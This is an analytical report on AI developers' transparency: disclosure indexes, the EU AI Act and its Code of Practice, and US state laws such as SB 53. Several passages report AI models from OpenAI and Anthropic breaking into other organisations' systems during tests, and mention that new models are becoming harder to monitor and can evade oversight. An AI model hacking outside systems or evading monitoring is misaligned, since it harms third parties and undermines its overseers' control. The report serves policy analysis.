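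Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the companies agreed to set up controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), and to give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems. Independent auditors will assess the companies, and an independent committee of each company's board will review internal progress reports on the controls.

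The company's own directors are therefore the main recipients of information. The auditors are external, but Duball mentions no duty to publish their findings or send them to the government. This is a step back on public disclosure from 2023, when companies promised the White House that they would publish a report for each significant model. The government announced no way of enforcing the accord. Trump, who opposes federal legislation on the subject, called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized one of its terms as "police yourselves".

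Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had circulated the first draft, according to sources that Duball cites in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Meta had never filed a report with the OECD. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said it was in the companies' own interest for people to feel that they were building AI safely, and that the companies would have to make the commitments more specific. Until they do, outsiders will find it hard to identify a breach.

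## Measuring how much companies disclose

Companies choose what to put in their system cards and G7 reports, so the documents are hard to compare. Two indexes make comparison easier by assessing every company on the same questions. Researchers led by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) have run the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. "Foundation model" means roughly the same as general-purpose AI model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index about twice a year, and one part of it covers disclosure.

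### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The Stanford index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 of them concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 36 concern what happens downstream, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. The researchers score one flagship model per company.

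One indicator in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* is "What is the cost of building the model?" IBM earned the point by estimating that its Granite model cost $10 million, with $4 million spent on processing data and the rest on experiments and training. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, earned it by giving a figure of around $7–8 million. No other company gave a cost. A rough estimate is enough to earn the point, which does not show that anyone has checked the figure.

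In 2023 the researchers searched for public information about ten companies. The next year they asked companies to report on each indicator, and fourteen did. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that these companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, released its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process.

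In 2025, only seven of the 23 companies the researchers contacted submitted reports. The researchers wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI, with help from an AI agent that searched for information. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant material the researchers had missed, so some of what companies publish is evidently hard to find.

Two researchers score each indicator separately and discuss disagreements. They then send the scores to the companies, which can contest them or disclose more. In 2025 this stage raised scores by almost 10 points on average, and AI21 Labs gained 19. The scores therefore partly reflect how much effort a company puts into the process. Reports that companies wrote themselves scored about twice as high as those the researchers wrote. Companies can reveal unpublished facts in their own reports, but secretive companies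 may also be less willing to write one.

The Stanford centre has partnerships with Google and with IBM, which scored highest in 2025. The researchers say these ties did not affect the scores.

### What companies disclosed in 2025

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31 between 2024 and 2025, and Mistral fell from 55 to 18. Mistral's fall partly reflects a change of model, from Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone could download, to Medium 3, whose weights Mistral did not release.

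Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15 percent of the available points. They earned 25 percent on usage data, 26 percent on computing power and 29 percent on the model's impact. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. Readers of a system card need this information because a model may do well on a test if the questions were in its training data.

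In its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), Partnership on AI describes uneven progress in how thirteen organisations document their models' effects. It warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and safeguards. IBM may also have less to protect, because its model cost $10 million, much less than the leading ones. Developers reveal least about the models that probably used the most computing power. These results fit the self-interest account of disclosure fairly well.

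The five Frontier Model Forum members that were assessed all scored in the middle, from Meta's 31 to Anthropic's 46. The forum is an industry body for AI safety. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. OpenAI and Anthropic got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. This could reflect a shared standard, but the two companies also sell similar products and so have similar information to withhold. Signatories of the EU's code of practice averaged about 11 points more than other companies, though the gap shrinks to about 4 without IBM.

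### How much of the fall remains

The averages for 2024 and 2025 cover different sets of companies. According to Stanford CRFM's website *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), four of the thirteen companies scored in 2025 were new: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them, the 2025 average rises from 40.7 to 49.2.

The 2024 average also needs to be limited to the nine companies that appear in both 2024 and 2025. Five of the fourteen developers in 2024, including Microsoft and Stability AI, were missing in 2025.

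| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| **Average** | **55.3** | **49.2** | **−6.1** |

The published average fell by 17.2 points, but the average for these nine companies fell by only 6.1. The newcomers' low scores account for 8.5 points of the difference. The other 2.6 points come from the departure of five developers that had averaged 62.6 in 2024.

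Of the nine companies, IBM and Writer made large gains, while the other seven all lost points. The median score, which a single very high score cannot pull up, fell from 55 to 41.

The researchers also rewrote most of the indicators, keeping nine unchanged, adapting 36 and writing 55 new ones. Several became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point with "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", but the researchers later judged answers such as "text generation" useless. A company now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained into the model in the later stages of development. Companies earned 89 percent of the points on capabilities in 2024 and 40 percent in 2025, and the stricter rules probably explain much of that drop.

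Other indicators became easier. Companies now need to name only their five largest data sources of each type. A company that doesn't know how much energy its training used can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that does. The totals don't show whether the easier indicators made up for the stricter ones. A company could have published the same information in both years and received different scores, so even the 6.1 points don't reliably measure growing secrecy.

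The indicators stayed the same from 2023 to 2024, but much of the rise in scores came from researchers asking companies for information. Bommasani and colleagues calculated that the information companies revealed during this process added 14.2 points to the 2024 average, which would otherwise have been about 44 instead of 58. The companies did become more open, since their reports are public.

Answers to the same question in different years are better evidence of a decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power. In 2025 neither company disclosed the same information about its new flagship model. Meta gave the type and number of chips it used for Llama 2, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type and published no technical report. Some leading companies clearly became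 more secretive, though the size of the overall change is unknown.

The latest edition that Stanford CRFM lists, from December 2025, covers the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, so it is too old to show how the companies have responded to the laws now in force. The researchers expect the next edition to show more openness about training data, because the EU now requires companies to publish a summary of it.

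### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026) came out in July and covers nine companies, with evidence up to June 3. The institute's staff gather public information on 37 indicators in six areas and send each company a survey. Seven outside experts then give letter grades for the areas they know about, deciding for themselves how much weight each indicator deserves. The institute averages their grades.

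One of the six areas is information sharing. The table compares its grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and with the latest Stanford scores.

| Company | Information sharing, winter 2025 | Information sharing, summer 2026 | Stanford index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A− | B+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | B | B− | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− | 41 (Google) |
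| Meta | D− | D+ | 31 |
| xAI | C | D | 14 |
| Z.ai | C− | D | Not scored |
| Alibaba | D+ | D | 26 |
| DeepSeek | C− | D− | 32 |
| Mistral | Not graded | D− | 18 |

Six of the eight companies with two grades did worse in 2026, while Google DeepMind and Meta improved. This comparison is fairer than the one between the Stanford averages because the institute kept the same ten indicators for information sharing and added only one expert to the panel. Still, the experts may have weighted the indicators differently the second time.

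The two indexes broadly agree on which companies disclose most, but they measure different things. The institute's information-sharing area has no indicators on training data or computing power. OpenAI earned a B− there, although it scored zero on computing power and on basic information about its model in the Stanford index. DeepSeek shares the lowest grade in the institute's area with Mistral, yet it came fourth in the Stanford index among the eight companies that both cover. It had released its model's weights and described its training hardware, which earn points only in the Stanford index. The institute's index does not include IBM because it selects companies mainly for the capability of their models.

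Some of the ten indicators have little to do with disclosure. Companies get credit for supporting a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and their involvement in debates over AI regulation also counts. A company could therefore publish everything about its models and still lose marks for its positions on AI policy.

Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. It was the first survey xAI had missed since the first edition.

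The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't describe its practices. A low grade is therefore better evidence that a company discloses little than that it is reckless. The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are true, so a high grade is reliable only if the company reported honestly.

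### Scores as evidence of a norm

An index is most useful for the first test of a norm, which is how widely companies comply with it. But the total scores are a poor guide even to compliance, because researchers chose the indicators and weighted them equally. A company gets as many points for publishing its terms of use as for disclosing the size of its training data. It loses a point for not publishing an organisation chart, though probably few people outside the project think it should publish one.

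Single indicators are more informative. In 2025 twelve of the thirteen companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the point for testing a model's risks before release and publishing the results when the model was released. Amazon, Google and Meta did not, though all three had promised the White House in 2023 to report on their safety tests. A company that reported late could keep that promise without earning the point. But if publishing risk results on release day was a norm in mid-2025, most of these companies did not follow it.

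The Stanford reports also include some of the companies' reasons for withholding information, which bear on the third test. Anthropic said the information for 27 indicators was proprietary. Google acknowledged withholding information on 30 indicators and gave more specific reasons for some of them. It argued, for example, that figures on computing could help competitors work out its methods and attackers find weaknesses. Most of these reasons are claims that the company is entitled to keep the information secret, and few resemble an excuse for breaking a rule. The companies also gave them in response to researchers' questions, so they don't show that anyone else expected an answer.

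An index may still help a norm of disclosure form, because it replaces a vague demand for openness with specific requests. Bommasani and colleagues cite Kogen's 2022 study of Ranking Digital Rights, an index of technology companies' policies on privacy and free expression. Kogen examined internal documents and interviewed companies and campaigners, and concluded that the index had clearly been influential. IBM seems to have taken the Stanford index seriously, since almost all its answers in 2025 followed the format of the researchers' examples.

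The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company told the researchers that its team was too busy. Another said this sort of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

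## The European Union's duties for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act made several kinds of disclosure compulsory. Since August 2, 2025, any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market has had to document it, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most powerful models also have to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not fine companies for ignoring these duties until August 2, 2026. It enforces them through its AI Office.

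Under its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, images or video. A company that adapts someone else's model takes on these duties only if the adaptation uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most businesses that fine-tune a model therefore don't have these duties.

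### What every provider must produce

Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the current text of a provider's four basic duties.

| What the provider must produce | Who receives it | Are open-source models exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of the model, its training and its tests | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes, unless they pose systemic risk |
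| Information on the model's capabilities and limits | Companies that build the model into their products | Yes, unless they pose systemic risk |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | No set recipient | No |
| A summary of the training content | The public | No |

The technical documentation must include the model's architecture and size, how the provider trained it, where the data came from, and how much computing power and energy the training used. OpenAI withheld most of this from its GPT-4 report in 2023. European regulators can now demand this information, but the public still has no right to see it.

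The information that providers give other companies should help them understand the model and meet their own legal duties. For example, a firm that builds software for sorting job applications has to follow the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which is difficult if it knows little about the model it uses. Providers can still protect their trade secrets.

Providers need a copyright policy because EU law allows companies to copy and analyse works they can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved the rights. Many websites reserve their rights in a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of the site that automated programs should not access. Providers must have a way to detect and respect these reservations, but the Act does not require them to publish the policy.

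### The public summary of training content

The AI Office published a template for the training summary in July 2025. In it, providers first outline the kinds and rough amounts of data they used, then describe each source, and finally explain how they respected copyright reservations and removed illegal content.

| Source of the data | What the template asks for |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The names of the large ones and a general description of the rest |
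| Content licensed from rights holders | Whether the provider has such licences, and for which kinds of content |
| Websites the provider scraped | The names of its crawlers, the collection period, and the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content |
| Users | Whether the provider used their data, and from which services |
| Other AI models | Which models generated training data, if they are on the market |

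Smaller firms can list fewer domains. Providers report the amount of text by choosing one of three bands, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave a figure of 1.2 trillion tokens, which is far more exact than EU law now requires.

A newspaper that finds its website among the listed domains knows that the provider scraped it. If the website is not listed, the provider may still have scraped it, because the provider need not name 90 percent of the domains it scraped. A novelist cannot check whether a particular book was used, because the template does not ask providers to list individual works.

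Hugging Face completed the template early for SmolLM3, a small open language model, and a group of Swiss research institutions did the same for Apertus, an open model they released in September 2025. Both developers trained mainly on public datasets, so a reader can find the names in the template, download the datasets and search them for a particular website. The template would reveal less about a model whose developer scraped the web itself, bought licences and used its customers' conversations.

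Models on the market by August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Hugging Face released SmolLM3 in July 2025, so it completed the template voluntarily, though a company whose business is sharing models openly gives up little by doing so.

Larger developers disclosed less. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, many had provided only sketchy information by August 2026, or none at all. Some of the gaps may concern older models whose deadline has not passed. Even so, in the first year, when the duty carried no penalty, many companies did not treat a proper public summary as an obligation. This is consistent with the Stanford index, in which training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least.

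Even a complete summary of the training data would not explain how the provider selected it. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that disclosing what a dataset contains will not make companies accountable while the practices, standards and reasons behind it stay hidden. For instance, if a provider filters out some websites as low quality, a list of the remaining ones does not explain how it judged quality. Gebru and colleagues included questions about such choices in their datasheets in 2018.

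### Extra duties for the most powerful models

The Act imposes further duties on providers of models with systemic risk, meaning models that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes systemic risk in any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, which is a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities are comparable. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception, but the Commission decides.

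Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing power in advance, so the notice may arrive before training is finished and before the public knows the model exists.

Article 55 sets out four duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The first, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, is to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

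In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission's examples of risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI and threats to fundamental rights. Most also appear in companies' own safety frameworks, but a company can drop a risk from its framework unless a law requires the company to include it.

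The system depends heavily on what providers report about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy organisations, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. They want the EU to be able to verify providers' claims about computing power and test results. Without such checks, a provider that underestimated its computing power could avoid the extra duties unnoticed.

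### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with input from companies, researchers and campaigners. The Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55 until the EU adopts formal technical standards. Other providers must show compliance another way.

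The Code has three chapters: transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two apply to all providers, while the third applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk.

The Code's transparency chapter includes a documentation form that collects in one place the information the Act requires. It shows whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Signatories keep the form up to date and store old versions for ten years. The Code encourages them to consider publishing some of the information, but does not require it.

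In the copyright chapter, signatories promise to obey robots.txt and not to get around paywalls when they collect data. They also promise to take steps against output that infringes copyright and to give rights holders a way to complain. These promises are more specific than the Act's requirement to have a copyright policy. A publisher can check whether a known crawler ignored its robots.txt file, but may not recognise a crawler that hides its identity.

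Under the safety chapter, a company prepares two main documents. The safety framework must state which risks the company will accept. The model report applies the framework to a particular model and contains the test results, a description of the safeguards and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The company should normally give the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market.

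A model report resembles a system card, but its main reader is a regulator. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They also have to bring in independent evaluators, which the Seoul commitments did not require, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone suitable.

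A provider's report still depends on many of its own judgements. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that providers largely decide what "safe" means, when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. The law does not require them to disclose these as choices. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such decisions, which would make them visible without dictating them. This would make providers easier to compare, but a provider could still choose a weak standard and describe it accurately.

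### Who signed

The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He also said, more broadly, that Europe was on the wrong path on AI.

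xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. In effect, it agreed to send the regulator confidential reports on its models' risks but rejected the standard documentation form. Neither company escaped the Act itself, so xAI must show by other means that it meets the rules on documentation and copyright, and Meta must do so for everything.

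Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission promises signatories greater trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. A company that doesn't believe in disclosure might sign for this reason alone, so the list of signatories is weak evidence of a norm. Meta's refusal is somewhat more informative, because the company accepted the prospect of closer scrutiny to avoid the commitments.

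### What the Commission can do

The Commission has increasingly severe powers over these models. Under Article 91 it can request documents and information. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93 it can order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

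It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. The EU's privacy law allows fines of up to 4 percent of turnover, and its law on online platforms allows up to 6 percent.

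The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments agreed in 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which concern particular uses of AI, but not the duties for general-purpose models. The high-risk rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other laws already regulate, 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

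In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues with providers as its "first tool of choice". It held these talks throughout the first year and expected to intensify them after August 2026, using its formal powers only where talks were not enough. If a provider offers commitments on a systemic risk during talks under Article 93, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. This could fix a problem faster than a dispute over a fine, but the public would learn little unless the Commission published the commitments.

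As another safeguard for the year without penalties, the Commission planned to rely on formal alerts from a panel of independent scientists, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*. But in August 2026, after that year had ended, the Commission described the panel's first meeting as recent, so the panel can't have done much during the year.

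### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. He describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv explains that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

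The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that these companies had not published a training summary or had ignored informal questions. The Commission sent separate questions about safety to some developers of the most advanced models, asking how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies, and she said some developers had not received the safety questions because they were already in close contact with the Commission.

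The Commission then took up the incidents of that summer, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on September 11 the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to get their models under control and raised the possibility of a recall. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites Euronews as reporting that the two companies had voluntarily handed over some documents, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The episode shows why the dialogues need legal powers behind them, since a company that shares documents voluntarily also chooses which ones to share.

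In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to a report that Uuk summarizes, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Three months after its first requests, the Commission was still collecting information. The open letter to EU leaders urged it to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, to fine the companies and remove models from the market.

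### Does the Act cover models in testing?

Companies could defend themselves by citing the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin believe this exemption covers incidents during testing. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori explains that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts a product on the market. He finds no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

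The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duties for the most advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. The duty to notify supports this reading, since it can arise before a model is finished. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, but this seems to mean deliberate trials, and it is unclear whether it includes a model that escapes from a test by accident.

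The answer matters most for internal deployment, because if the companies are right, the AI Office may have little power to demand information about models they have not released. The defence is weaker for a model that is already on sale, even if the incident happened in a test.

### Whether the AI Office has enough staff

In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) drew attention to the size of the unit that would evaluate models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, the nonprofit that had scored companies' safety frameworks, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. She wanted them to focus on the few companies with the most capable models.

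A Commission official gave Soares a fuller count of 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The critics' figures are close to the size of a single team, so they may have left out other staff who contribute to enforcement. The Commission has asked for 38 more people, but the request depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all the new staff joined the compliance and safety teams, those teams would together have 110 people. Pour Demain, in a report cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

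The Office can also draw on outside help. The scientific panel has 60 members, and an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, advises on testing models. Asked about capacity in June, Virkkunen pointed to support from the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission has also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. These could be especially useful to a small regulator, because an employee or business customer may know that a provider's documentation is wrong long before an official has time to check it.

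The Office's workload is growing as well, because it now enforces the Act's rules for AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Requests for information are easy to send, but the Office then has to read the answers and check whether they are true.

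## The disclosure laws of California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU AI Act, but three states have passed disclosure laws for frontier models: California in September 2025, New York that December and Illinois in July 2026. These laws cover fewer companies and fewer kinds of risk than the European rules, but they make more of the information public. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies prepare their main safety documents for the AI Office, whereas all three states require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments.

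### The bill California rejected

California first tried to regulate what developers do. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety protocol before training started and a way to shut the model down, according to a later summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. *SB 1047* would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if they had disclosed everything about it. They could not have used such a model for most purposes other than training and testing. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year.

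Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

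Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It has the same computing threshold and takes no more account of where people use a model, so his first two objections apply to it too. The main difference is that SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they do and lets them decide whether to release a model. It also partly meets his request for evidence, since companies have to produce some.

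### "Trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, to lead a report on how the state should govern AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), published in June 2025, took no position on any bill but recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". The report argued that the state should rely on developers to describe the risks of their models and their own safety practices, because they know the most about their models, but that outsiders should be able to check what they say. It therefore recommended protecting whistleblowers and independent researchers, and collecting reports of harm. It treated transparency as a means to accountability that often isn't enough without verification.

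One of the report's historical examples is the seat belt. Volvo introduced the modern version in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars from 1968. In a 1984 Washington Post poll, 65 percent of Americans still opposed mandatory seat belt laws, which hardly anyone questions now. Legal rules came well before general acceptance and probably helped to create it.

The California report concluded that the AI industry had not yet settled on norms for transparency. Its evidence was the 2024 Stanford index, in which developers' transparency scores averaged 34 percent for training data and 15 percent for their models' impact after release.

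### The legislature's finding about existing practice

SB 53 began as a bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. Wiener added the publication requirements in July 2025, a month after the expert report. Lawmakers found in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) that the major developers had already established "the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks as an industry best practice". But some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient, so they concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardised.

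This finding is compatible with the expert report's because the two concern different kinds of disclosure. Safety frameworks had spread quickly, but information about training data and downstream effects had not.

The finding is good evidence that the practice was common, but weaker evidence that it was a norm. In Jurkovich's terms, a "best practice" may be praiseworthy without being obligatory. Lawmakers created the obligation partly because some companies were not acting as if they already had one. The bill's supporters also had a reason to stress existing practice, since it made the new duties look like a small burden. New York's legislature later adopted almost the same finding, which adds little independent evidence, and the Illinois act contains no findings.

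SB 53 went well beyond common practice by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments by the day they release a model. Most companies in the 2025 Stanford index did not earn the index's point for this.

### What SB 53 requires

The law took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

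| Duty under SB 53 | Smaller frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Yes, basic facts only | Yes, including risk assessments |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
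| Respect whistleblower protections | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous channel |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The last row means that a start-up that has raised billions from investors but earns little could count as a smaller developer. The Attorney General could not then seek this penalty from it, even if it published nothing.

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The definition does not cover harms such as biased results or copyright infringement.

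A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, from capability thresholds to the security of unreleased models. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law sets no minimum standard for any topic, but it requires the company to follow its own framework, which makes voluntary promises enforceable.

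This could encourage companies to promise less. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Promises that appear only in the voluntary policy are presumably harder for the state to enforce.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to follow its framework. A system card can serve as the report if it contains all of this. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has no section on intended use, so OpenAI needs to state the uses elsewhere.

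SB 53 does not treat internal deployment as a release, so a model that only its developer uses needs no transparency report. Instead, large developers send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters. Developers send these summaries, which are not public, every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule.

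Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks, but the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The new whistleblower protections cover employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or their superiors if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a serious danger to the public. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. An engineer outside the safety teams does not get these protections, though California's general whistleblower law covers reports of illegal conduct.

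Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty. A single fine of $1 million would be less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is at least 3 percent. Fines for repeated violations could add up, but bad publicity may worry a large company more than the fines.

### A framework from before the law

OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53. Comparing it with the ten topics shows roughly how much a leading developer already covered voluntarily.

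| Topic in SB 53 | Did OpenAI's April 2025 framework cover it? |
|---|---|
| National, international and industry standards | Barely |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Yes, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement |
| Safeguards for models that reach a threshold | Yes |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | Yes, though in more detail for release |
| Assessment by third parties | Yes, where OpenAI thought it warranted and feasible |
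| Updates to the framework | Yes |
| Security of unreleased model weights | Yes, with examples of controls |
| Response to critical safety incidents | Only in part |
| Internal governance | Yes, with a staff advisory group and oversight by the board |
| Risks from internal use, including models that evade oversight | Only in part, since evading safeguards was a subject for further research |

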